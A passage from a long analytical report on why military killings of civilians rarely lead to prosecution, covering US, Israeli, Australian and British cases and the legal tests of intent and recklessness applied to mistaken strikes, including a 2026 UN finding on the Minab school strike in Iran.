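In 1974 the Pentagon began requiring each service to keep a central file of war crimes investigations. When journalists asked for the Navy's file, which should also have covered the Marines, the Navy replied that its depository "did not contain any records". The Lever's *Is the Pentagon Hiding War Crimes* reports that, according to government auditors, Central Command officials also appeared to routinely lose or misplace records of allegations.

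The team therefore gathered cases from news archives, human rights reports and documents on detainee abuse that the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained in court. It then requested the military's records on each case and repeatedly sued to get them. After four years it had 781 cases with more than 1,800 alleged victims.

Investigators dismissed at least 65 percent of the cases because they did not believe a crime had taken place. In 151 cases, or 19 percent, they found probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime, broken the rules of engagement or used force without justification. Courts convicted 130 of the 572 alleged perpetrators in those cases, or 23 percent. Fewer than one in five appear to have been sentenced to any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months. Commanders almost never faced consequences for what their troops had done.

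Some of the 572 were never charged, but the share who were is unknown. The database lists the offences that investigators thought they had substantiated, but records of the actual charges can be nearly impossible to get.

Some allegations are false and others are impossible to prove, so a high dismissal rate does not prove a cover-up. But some of the dismissals are hard to accept. Soldiers came home and told women, health workers and job interviewers that they had murdered civilians or prisoners, but investigators concluded that they could not substantiate these confessions.

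The conviction rate is probably overstated, because the military keeps records of convictions longer and releases them more freely than records of acquittals and dismissals. If the journalists could trace 90 percent of the people with convictions but only half of the others, a true rate of 14 percent would appear as 23 percent. The database cannot show how many war crimes American troops committed, since it contains only those that someone reported, the military investigated and the journalists could find.

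The journalists left out drone strikes because the military does not typically treat them as crimes. Comparing ground troops with air crews therefore requires looking at individual cases.

### Two massacres and two mistaken air strikes

| | Killed | Cause found | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai, Vietnam, 1968 | 347 to 504 | Deliberate killing of villagers | One murder conviction, with a life sentence later cut |
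| Haditha, Iraq, 2005 | 24 | Murder charges, but a conviction only for negligence | One demotion |
| Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | At least 42 | Hospital mistaken for a Taliban-held building | 16 people disciplined, none tried |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021 | 10 | Aid worker mistaken for a bomber | None |

At My Lai, American infantrymen spent a morning shooting unarmed villagers, most of them women, children and old men. The Army first reported a victory over 128 enemy fighters. It investigated properly only a year later, after Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had heard about the massacre from soldiers who were there, wrote to members of Congress. The Army charged about two dozen men, but courts-martial convicted only Lieutenant William Calley, who was sentenced to life in prison for murdering 22 people. Within days, President Nixon had him moved from prison to house arrest. Reviewing officials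 cut the sentence to 20 years and then to ten, and Calley was free after about three and a half years.

After a roadside bomb killed a Marine at Haditha, his squad killed men, women and children in the street and in nearby houses. The Marines' first public statement blamed the bomb for 15 of the civilian deaths, and a criminal investigation started only after a reporter from Time magazine questioned that account. Prosecutors charged four Marines with murder, but three of the cases collapsed. The squad leader, Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to one count of negligent dereliction of duty and received a sentence that his lawyer called "essentially a parking ticket", according to the Pulitzer Center.

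One night in Kunduz, the crew of an AC-130 gunship was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates it had received led to an open field, so the crew picked a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. It was a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders. About a minute before opening fire, the crew sent the building's coordinates to headquarters. Headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. Military investigators blamed human error, compounded by equipment failures. They found that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but not intentionally. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, removing some from their posts and reprimanding others.

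The Kabul strike came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport. A drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for another bomber. He worked for an American aid group, and the containers he loaded into the car held water. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous", and the military admitted the mistake more than two weeks later, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements that day. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

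### Whether air strikes get gentler treatment

Prosecutors brought murder charges after both massacres but no charges after either air strike. The final punishments differed less, since the Haditha case ended in one demotion, arguably a lighter outcome than in Kunduz.

Soldiers who kill by mistake on the ground generally fare no worse than air crews, which suggests that air crews do not get special leniency. The In the Dark database includes many cases in which troops shot drivers dead because the drivers approached a checkpoint too fast or without paying attention, and investigators judged these shootings acceptable. The outcome seems to depend most on whether investigators believe that the killing was a mistake, whatever the weapon.

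The law partly justifies the lack of murder charges. Murder generally requires an intention to kill someone unlawfully, or at least a wanton disregard for life, so on the facts the inquiries found, nobody murdered the patients at Kunduz or the Ahmadi family. Crootof considers this high bar appropriate but says it creates a loophole for accidents, because people accused of recklessness can reply that accidents happen in war.

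But prosecutors can also bring charges other than murder. Dereliction of duty, the offence to which Wuterich pleaded guilty, requires only negligence. At Kunduz the military found breaches of its own rules, so commanders could have sent someone to trial for that offence. They chose administrative penalties instead, as the CIA did after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the defense secretary ordered even a letter of censure withdrawn.

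An air crew can face criminal charges for a mistake. In April 2002, near Kandahar, an American F-16 pilot mistook a night training exercise for an attack and bombed it, killing four Canadian soldiers. The Air Force charged the pilot and his flight leader with involuntary manslaughter. It later dropped those charges, reprimanded the pilot and fined him about $5,700 for dereliction of duty. The Kunduz attack fell into the same legal category, a mistaken attack with too little checking, and killed ten times as many people. The two cases were probably treated differently because the dead near Kandahar were soldiers of an ally, whose government and newspapers could press for a prosecution.

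The difference between murder and mistake explains why no air crew stood trial for murder, but not why nobody stood trial on any charge. Investigators can also misjudge whether a killing was a mistake, particularly when they never speak to survivors.

### Israel

In Israel, the Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, part of the army's general staff, has carried out preliminary reviews of suspicious incidents in Gaza since 2014. It advises the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The chief lawyer's office also advises on the legality of military operations, so it may have to judge an attack that followed its own advice.

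The table's figures come from Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group. The West Bank column is from its 2024 report *Law Enforcement on Israeli Soldiers Suspected of Harming Palestinians and Their Property*, which relies on data the army released under freedom of information law. A Yesh Din researcher gave the Gaza figures in +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, published in September 2026.

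| | West Bank, 2018–2022 | Gaza, almost a decade to October 2023 | Gaza since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints or incidents | 862 | 664 | At least 1,456 by July 2024 |
| Criminal investigations | 258 | 41 | 4 after a preliminary review, at least 72 without one |
| Known result | 13 investigations led to indictments | 1 conviction | 2 convictions |

The West Bank complaints include 219 killings. The army investigated 107 of them and indicted one soldier. He had fired from a watchtower near Bethlehem at a family whose car had been in an accident, and killed Ahmad Manasra, who had come to help them. A court convicted the soldier of negligent homicide under a plea bargain and sentenced him to three months of community service in the army. Yesh Din also describes a soldier who was sentenced to 135 days in prison for stealing a mobile phone during an arrest.

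The army's policy is to open a criminal investigation immediately whenever its soldiers kill a Palestinian in the West Bank, except in "actual combat". Yesh Din argues that the army now reads this exception so broadly that it covers shootings at protests and checkpoints.

In Gaza the main obstacle is delay. The military's guidelines allow an initial 30 days for a preliminary review. By August 2026 the reviewers had finished examining about 150 of the 1,456 incidents. At that pace, the rest would take about 25 more years.

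That month the military opened criminal investigations into two of the best-known cases. In one, troops fired on a car carrying five-year-old Hind Rajab and six relatives in January 2024, and then on the ambulance sent to rescue her. In the other, troops killed 15 medics and rescue workers near Rafah in March 2025. *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) calls these the first criminal investigations into troops' conduct in the war. That can be true only of combat incidents the military has publicised, because Yesh Din counts dozens of earlier investigations, many of them into looting or the abuse of detainees.

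The military closed three other cases without a criminal investigation. One concerned the air strikes of April 2024 that killed seven staff of the aid group World Central Kitchen. The military said that it had mistaken people in the vehicles for armed Hamas operatives and that the convoy had left its agreed route. It concluded that the commanders' decisions "did not raise reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct". It had already dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three. The outcome closely resembles that of the Kunduz case. The other two cases concern the deaths of Doctors Without Borders staff, which the organisation blames on gunfire and a tank shell, so some ground troops as well as air crews avoided prosecution.

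The British monitoring group Action on Armed Violence examined 52 publicly reported cases in which Israel had said it would investigate harm to Palestinians. By August 2025, 46 of them, or 88 percent, had ended without accountability or remained unresolved, as Osman reports in *Israel closes 8 in 9 war crime allegations without charges*. The title is misleading because it counts unresolved cases as closed. According to Firstpost, the unresolved cases include the deaths of at least 112 people queueing for flour in February 2024 and an air strike that killed 45 at a tent camp that May.

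The military says that its reviews are continuing and that it opens a criminal investigation where it finds reasonable suspicion of a crime. It first called reports that its troops had shot 31 people on their way to collect food in June 2025 "false", then told The Guardian that the matter was still under review. The state also cites its own legal system as a reason for international courts not to intervene. That defence would be stronger if the reviews ended sooner. After almost three years of war, neither of the two known convictions was for killing anyone; one was for abusing detainees and the other for looting.

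Even a strong case may not reach a verdict. In March 2026 the Military Advocate General withdrew the indictment against five reservists accused of severely abusing a detainee at the Sde Teiman base. +972 Magazine points to political pressure, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Israel had returned the complainant to Gaza before he could testify. Both could have contributed to the decision to withdraw the indictment.

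### Australia

Australia has gone furthest towards trying its own soldiers for murder. In November 2020, after a four-year inquiry, the judge and reserve general Paul Brereton reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 Afghans in 23 incidents. He found that none were killed in the heat of battle. Some soldiers had placed weapons or radios beside bodies to make the dead look like fighters. The government set up a special office to work with the police, because prosecutors could not use evidence that Brereton had compelled soldiers to give against themselves.

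Prosecutors have charged two men with murder so far. Oliver Schulz, a former member of the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), has pleaded not guilty to murdering Dad Mohammad, an Afghan in his mid-twenties, in May 2012. Video from a helmet camera appears to show Schulz firing three shots at Mohammad as he lay on his back in a wheat field. The police charged Schulz in March 2023. When he entered his plea, neither side had seen all the evidence, because the government was still deciding what it could release without harming national security. According to Wark's *War crimes trial could be years away for ex-SAS soldier*, the prosecutor ruled out a trial in 2026.

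In April 2026, police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated soldier. He faces five counts of murder over the deaths of unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012. In an October interview reported in The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026), he denied murdering anyone. In 2023 he lost a defamation case against newspapers that had accused him of such killings, but a civil court needs only to find an allegation more likely true than false. Holmes reports in *The aspect of the Ben Roberts-Smith case Sly finds ‘quite interesting’* (2026) that he is on bail.

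Senior officers have faced less scrutiny. Brereton held commanders morally responsible for what happened under them, but found no evidence that they knew of or recklessly ignored the killings. In October 2026 the head of the armed forces acknowledged findings that the military had effectively lost control of its special forces in Afghanistan, but *Consequences murky for out-of-control special forces* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that the consequences remain unclear.

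### Britain

Britain has investigated similar allegations for longer and has not charged anyone. Operation Northmoor, a Royal Military Police investigation that began in 2014, examined alleged murders in 11 special forces raids in Afghanistan. It cost £10 million and closed in 2019 without charges, according to the BBC's *Closure of SAS investigation was premature, inquiry told*. In a separate investigation, Operation Cestro, the police referred three soldiers to military prosecutors, who took none of them to court, LBC reports.

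In December 2022 the government announced a public inquiry under a senior judge, Charles Haddon-Cave, into raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013 and into how the military had investigated them. The inquiry asked Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable, to assess Northmoor. He called it a failed investigation, with weak leadership, too few resources and inexperienced detectives. Commanders had been slow to refer allegations to the police, and investigators interviewed key witnesses years after the events. They had treated two people as suspects but arrested neither. *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*, from the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, stresses that Pughsley did not decide whether anyone had killed unlawfully.

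The inquiry has no bodies or intact crime scenes to examine, so it relies on photographs that troops took at the time to reconstruct the raids. Specialists in pathology, ballistics and blood patterns compare the photographs with the official account of each raid. For example, if soldiers reported shooting a man who was standing and aiming a rifle, his wounds and the blood on the wall should fit that account. The specialists also check whether the same weapon appears beside bodies from different raids, which would suggest that troops had planted it. The inquiry explains the method in its *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026).

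The inquiry had cost £58 million by September 2026 and had published no findings (Overton, *£58m and counting*, 2026). In October a military police investigator alleged that senior officers had obstructed the murder investigation and kept detectives from key evidence (Overton, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*, 2026). Most of the SAS personnel whom the inquiry approached refused to answer questions, although its investigators had found 10,000 photographs from the raids (Overton, *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings*, 2026). In November the inquiry's lead barrister said that some of the photographs, which appear to show Afghans shot in their beds, may be evidence of war crimes (World Socialist Web Site, *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds*, 2026).

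### The military's defence of its record

Armed forces often attribute the lack of convictions to poor battlefield evidence. Families bury the dead quickly, witnesses live in enemy territory, and soldiers move on, which makes murder hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. But evidence also disappears because investigators start late. Northmoor's detectives began work after the raids had ended, and Israel's reviewers have taken years over a task meant to take weeks. At My Lai and Haditha, false initial reports delayed the criminal investigations.

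The argument is weaker still for air strikes, which leave video, radio recordings, coordinates and the names of everyone who approved them. Investigators could reconstruct the Kunduz attack almost minute by minute. But the military usually lacks evidence from the ground, and in the war against Islamic State it seldom tried to collect any.

Commanders are right that honest mistakes are not murder. Imprisoning every pilot who hit the wrong building would be unjust, and it might make crews avoid lawful and necessary attacks. But an honest mistake can still be careless, and the defence of honest mistake has no bearing on the killings of prisoners that prosecutors allege in Australia. It also does not explain why American courts convicted fewer than a quarter of the suspects in cases where investigators had found probable cause.

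Military leaders also warn that fear of punishment may stop people from reporting mistakes. This is plausible, and an armed force that wants to fix a faulty targeting process needs its analysts to admit what they missed. SAS members who refused to answer questions may be an example, since their answers could lead to charges. However, they also stayed silent during years when no one was prosecuted.

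Impunity can also suppress reporting. In October 2022, soldiers at a West Bank checkpoint beat a Palestinian man, whom Yesh Din calls M., and cracked a bone in his leg. He did not complain, but told the group that he would have if he had been sure the soldiers would be punished, even if it meant losing his entry to Israel for years. Soldiers may reason the same way after a pardon like Lorance's, because they risk their friendships and careers by testifying and may then see the conviction erased.

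The American military already has a way to encourage candour while keeping the option of punishment. After a serious aircraft crash, the Air Force usually holds two investigations. A safety board looks only for causes and promises witnesses that commanders will not use their statements to discipline them. A separate board gathers its own evidence, which commanders and courts may use. The same arrangement would suit investigations of mistaken strikes. An analyst could tell the safety board that she had approved a target without opening the file, and the second board could use computer records to establish whether she had done so.

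## When a mistaken attack is a war crime

Carelessly approving a target without opening its file does not alone make an analyst a war criminal, even if the target turns out to be a school full of people. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026), a legal analysis published a month after the Minab strike, points out that not every breach of the law of armed conflict is a crime.

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who directed the war against Islamic State in 2017, gave the military's view, quoted in LobeLog's *UN*: "It's not a war crime to accidentally kill civilians." He was right about pure accidents. Courts and lawyers disagree about whether it is a war crime when people see that they might be making a mistake and attack anyway.

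### Three crimes in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute is the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Its Article 8 lists the war crimes the court can try. Three of them matter most for air strikes in a war between states.

| Provision | Crime | What the prosecutor must prove about the attacker's mind |
|---|---|---|
| 8(2)(b)(i) | Attacking civilians who are taking no direct part in hostilities | Meant civilians to be the object of the attack |
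| 8(2)(b)(ii) | Attacking civilian objects | Meant a civilian object to be the object of the attack |
| 8(2)(b)(iv) | Launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm | Knew that the attack would cause harm on that scale |

The crime of excessive harm is narrower than the rule of proportionality. The rule forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, whereas the crime requires knowledge, and the harm must be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" military advantage. If an officer brings down a block of flats because a soldier is watching a road from its roof, and knows that forty families are inside, the officer commits the crime. An officer who carelessly assumes that the families have left may break the rule without committing the crime.

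Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets intent and knowledge as the general test for the mental element of a crime. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance, such as a building's use as a school, if they are aware that it exists. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeals judges ruled in 2014 that foreseeing a consequence means being virtually certain of it, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

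Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses people if it means they lacked the required state of mind. The treaty does not explicitly require the mistake to be reasonable. A crew that honestly mistakes a lorry full of drainpipes for a rocket launcher does not intend to attack a civilian object, even if any careful crew would have looked again. But the more unreasonable the mistake, the harder it is to persuade a court that it was honest.

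The gunship crew at Kunduz meant to hit the building it hit but did not know it was a hospital. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) calls the legal question "exceedingly complex", partly because lawyers use the word "intention" in several ways. On the usual reading of Articles 30 and 32, the attack was a war crime only if the crew both aimed at the building and knew it was civilian.

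### One strike, four states of mind

Suppose an officer approves the bombing of a building that the target database lists as an enemy radio station. The building has been a clinic for three years, and the bomb kills 12 patients. The rows of the table differ only in the officer's state of mind.

| What the officer knew and did | State of mind | Guilty under the Rome Statute? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? |
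|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a clinic and wanted to kill the patients | Intention | Yes | Yes |
| Knew it was a clinic, had nothing against the patients, but needed one more strike to meet a daily quota | Knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Read a note that it might now be a clinic, thought this could well be true, and did not check | Recklessness | Probably not | Yes |
| Never opened the file that contained the note | Negligence | No | No |

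Under the Rome Statute, only the officer with the quota is liable. If recklessness is enough, the officer who read the note is also liable, but the one who never opened the file is not.

Oddly, this second boundary puts the officer who did more of her job at greater risk of prison. Courts can reduce the problem by examining why an officer did not look. If she left a file closed because she suspected what was in it, she was already aware of the risk, but she may not have been if she simply had 200 others to approve by noon.

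The officer who never opened the file could still face trial at home for dereliction of duty. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), calls that charge a more realistic basis for holding individuals accountable for Minab than the Rome Statute.

A long target list makes the mental element harder to apply. Suppose the officer approves 100 buildings at once and knows that about one in ten entries is wrong, so she is 90 percent confident about any single building. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all 100 entries are right is about one in 38,000 (0.9^100), and she can be virtually certain that the strikes will destroy some civilian buildings. The Rome Statute does not specify whether each strike or the whole list counts as one attack. If a court counts each strike separately, she took a risk 100 times, but if it counts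 the list as one attack, she arguably knew that she was attacking civilian objects, though not which ones.

### Galić and the recklessness test

The main precedent for convicting people of reckless attacks comes from the UN's International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. From 1992 to 1994, Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Their snipers and gunners killed people who were fetching water, riding trams and queueing for food. The trial judges convicted him in 2003 of attacks on civilians, among other crimes, and the appeals judges raised his sentence from 20 years to life in 2006.

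Additional Protocol I makes it a serious crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The Galić judges held that this word covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. They relied on a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

One passage of the trial judgment seems to go further by requiring only that the attacker "should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, which sounds like negligence. The judges added that in doubtful cases the prosecution must show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

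The Galić judgment is weaker authority for a case like Minab than its wording suggests. Galić's forces fired on civilians for almost two years and the judges found that the campaign was deliberate, so his conviction did not depend on where negligence ends and recklessness begins. The tribunal did not have to decide whether a staff officer who relies on an old database entry is reckless.

Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime under customary law. Just Security's *The UN Report and Indiscriminate Attacks in Yemen* describes one view that it is a crime to use a weapon with wide effects while consciously disregarding the risk to civilians, and another that the attacker must intend to strike them. The difference matters less in practice because international courts treat the use of such weapons as strong evidence of intent. For example, someone who fires unguided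 rockets into a crowded market can hardly claim to have expected to hit only soldiers.

A failure to take precautions can be evidence in the same way. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure can help to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness. The institute goes too far in concluding that the failure at Minab was so obvious that the planners could hardly deny having intended an unlawful attack or accepted the risk of one. The building's use was obvious to anyone who looked at a new picture, but that does not show what people who had only the old one believed.

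### The review of NATO's bombing

The tribunal also had jurisdiction over NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, which killed about 500 civilians. Its prosecutor set up a committee to advise whether to open a criminal investigation, and in June 2000 the committee recommended against opening one. The committee's report, on the ICTY website, examines five incidents in detail, including the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

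The committee accepted that recklessness could be enough for a war crime. On the embassy attack, it found that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when another agency had given them wrong information. That reasoning would protect most people involved in the Minab strike, because Central Command's officers relied on a record from the Defense Intelligence Agency. It does not settle whether someone at that agency was reckless.

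The committee came closest to finding recklessness in the bombing of a passenger train at the Grdelica gorge. An aircraft launched a bomb at a railway bridge, and the train moved onto the bridge before the bomb struck. The crew then launched a second bomb at the bridge, which also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second bomb showed recklessness, but agreed that the incident did not justify an investigation.

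NATO answered the committee's questions only in general terms, and the committee tended to assume that NATO's public explanations were honest. Recklessness is hard to find that way, because the evidence of what a planner knew is in internal messages that only the armed force can supply.

The committee also wrote that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate just because they fail in a few. This standard is fair to a force that carries out thousands of strikes, but it makes the legal judgment depend on the overall error rate, which armed forces have measured badly.

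### Artillery error in Gotovina

In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns as they retook territory from Croatian Serbs. The towns contained military targets, so the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the shells that landed elsewhere were misses or deliberate attacks on civilians.

If a shell landed within 200 metres of a military target, the trial judges accepted that the gunners might have been aiming at it. If it landed farther away, they treated it as evidence of an unlawful attack. Largely on this basis, they found the shelling unlawful, and in 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison for this and other crimes.

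In November 2012, the appeals judges acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. All five agreed that the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at 200 metres. A shell's likely error depends on the gun, the range and the wind. The majority held that without the 200-metre rule, the remaining evidence could not prove an unlawful attack. The two dissenting judges thought it could, citing Gotovina's order to put the towns, rather than particular targets in them, under artillery fire.

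A prosecutor who wants to infer intention from errors needs a sound estimate of how many errors an honest attacker would make. Test firings can supply that estimate for artillery, and the equivalent for a target list would be the measured false-positive rate at the threshold in use. If honest use of a system wrongly marks 10 percent of people, a list with 12 percent errors proves little about intention, but one with 60 percent errors needs an explanation.

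### What a commander must have known

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes that they did not order. The prosecutor must prove four things:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
- The commander knew, or "should have known", that they were committing it or about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it to the authorities.
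- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

"Should have known" is a negligence test, which is easier to meet than the test for the soldiers themselves. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a stricter test, under which the commander must have had information that gave reason to know of the crimes. The Rome Statute also sets a stricter test for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

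A colonel's pilots deliberately fire on farmers three times. Reports of the attacks reach headquarters, but the colonel never reads them. The pilots have committed war crimes, and the colonel may be guilty too, because a competent commander would have read the reports.

If the pilots had honestly mistaken the farmers for fighters, they would have committed no crime under the Rome Statute. The colonel would then have no subordinate's crime to answer for, even if many reports went unread. Command responsibility therefore does not make a commander liable for a strike that subordinates carried out by honest mistake. A commander who orders a strike knowing that the target is civilian, however, is liable for the commander's own crime.

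Even when subordinates have clearly committed crimes, convicting their commanders is difficult. In 2016, the ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba over murders, rapes and pillage by his militia in the Central African Republic. Two years later, a majority of the appeals judges acquitted him. They held that the trial judges had not properly weighed the measures he took or the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

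### The UN finding on Minab

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran applied the recklessness test to the Minab strike. The Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022, and the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it. Its report, A/HRC/63/61, draws on interviews with 73 people, satellite imagery, photographs and video, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The report also covers Iran's repression of protesters, which the mission found to include crimes against humanity.

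The mission first found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which ruled out a stray missile or collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring base. It then found that the building was clearly identifiable as a school, with no evidence of military use.

*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission considered the failure to update and verify the target "beyond mere negligence", because the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object. The wording follows Galić closely. On this reasoning, the missing precautions were both a breach of the duty to verify and evidence of recklessness.

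News reports differ on the facts behind this conclusion. A Reuters story, which remains online as The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, said that the United States had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, notes that Reuters later corrected this to refer to the school's closeness to the naval base.

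The mission named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The Rome Statute has no such separate crime, so the finding rests on customary law. Arab News' *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime* reports that the same mission had found in March that Israel committed the crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object" when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in 2025. The mission did not make that finding against the United States over Minab, presumably because it did not think the planners knew that the building was a school.

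Its approach had a precedent in an earlier UN commission's use of a recklessness test for air strikes by the American-led coalition in Syria. One of those strikes, near the village of Sha'fah, killed 16 civilians, 12 of them children (The Nation's *UN Accuses US-Allied Forces of War Crimes in Syria* quotes the commission's findings).

The standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is the standard for an ICC arrest warrant and is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. The finding is also about the United States as a country and does not identify a person who was reckless.

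The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports hall and homes in the city of Lamerd, also on 28 February, which it said killed 22 civilians. It attributed the attack to Precision Strike Missiles, which scatter tungsten pellets over a wide area. According to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the mission reasoned that the choice of that weapon made the attack disproportionate. Additional Protocol I treats disproportionate attacks as one kind of indiscriminate attack, so the two descriptions are consistent. Central Command had denied in March launching any strikes into Lamerd on 28 February.

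### The American response and the legal objections

The United States did not answer the mission's June requests for information and meetings, and the State Department did not immediately comment on the report. Officials had earlier said that American operations comply with the law of armed conflict. In June, Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Michael Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, had said in March that "sometimes tragic mistakes occur", according to DAWN's *US and Israel apparent war crimes in Iran and Lebanon demand action* (2026). Both statements could be true and the mission could still be right, because a reckless attacker also hits civilians by mistake.

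Some of the critics were lawyers who opposed the war. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the American and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression and says both countries undoubtedly committed war crimes in it, but rejects the fact-finding mission's analysis. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

The case for recklessness is weakest in its evidence of awareness, because recklessness requires a person who saw the risk. The analyst who identified the school in 2019 knew what the building was but did not approve the strike, and the people who approved it apparently did not know of the analyst's finding. Combining one person's knowledge with another's decision does not legitimately establish a guilty mind, so a country can have the relevant information and still carry out the strike without any individual being reckless.

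CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence is the best public evidence of recklessness. If it is accurate, someone knew that old records needed checking and chose not to wait. Whether that was criminal depends on what the alerts contained. A warning that the record for this building, on a site beside a town, had not been verified for years would support a finding of recklessness. A general notice covering hundreds of records would support it much less, since a commander might have assumed that nearly all of them were still correct.

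The word "indiscriminate" is also a problem, because it usually describes attacks that cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians, such as shelling a whole town. The Minab missiles were accurate, and the planners had chosen one building. The mission can reply that the legal definition includes any attack not directed at a specific military objective, and that a school is not one. But if every attack on a misidentified building is indiscriminate, then nearly all mistaken strikes are, and only recklessness separates the criminal ones from the rest.

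The breach of the duty to verify is easier to establish. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the strike violated the laws of war and was not "a blameless mistake". It left investigators to determine whether anyone had acted deliberately or recklessly. That was a sounder position on the evidence then available, and leaks since then have strengthened the case for recklessness but have not proved it.

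### Who could try the case

The ICC can normally try crimes committed in a member state or by a citizen of one. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, so an American strike on an Iranian town falls outside the court's jurisdiction. The Security Council could refer the case to the court, but the United States could veto the referral.

Iran could accept the ICC's jurisdiction by declaration without joining the court, including for past events. The declaration would cover a whole situation, so it would also expose Iranian officials to investigation, for example over the killing of protesters. The ICC may already have jurisdiction over Iranian attacks abroad. In The Jerusalem Post, one advocate of prosecutions argues that the court could act on alleged Iranian crimes in Cyprus and Jordan, which are both members.

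National courts have priority even where the ICC has jurisdiction. The ICC cannot take a case that a state is already investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. An administrative inquiry like the Pentagon's into Minab would probably not be enough to block an ICC case, because the test concerns criminal proceedings against particular people. Under universal jurisdiction, courts in other countries can try some war crimes wherever they happened, but they need the suspect and the evidence, and serving senior officials often have immunity.

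The United States has also tried to deter the court. Trump authorised sanctions in February 2025, and by the end of that year his administration had imposed them on 11 ICC judges and prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any US assets the officials hold and bar American companies from serving them, so a judge in The Hague can lose a credit card or an email account. O'Brien (2026), in *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability*, sees the sanctions as part of a wider American claim to be above international law.

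Most of those sanctions concern the court's work on Gaza. Palestine joined the ICC in 2015, which gives the court jurisdiction over crimes there even though Israel is not a member. In November 2024, the judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. In July 2025, they refused to withdraw the warrants while Israel challenged the court's jurisdiction, and that December the appeals judges rejected a separate Israeli challenge to the investigation. The court has no police force and cannot hold a trial without the accused, so it relies on member states to arrest the two men.

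The main allegations against the two men are about starvation. The warrants also accuse them, as civilian superiors, of responsibility for intentional attacks on civilians. On that charge, the judges found that the prosecutor's material supported findings about only two incidents, even after more than a year of bombing and at the lower standard of proof. This suggests how hard it is to establish intention for individual strikes.

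### What a state owes without a guilty individual

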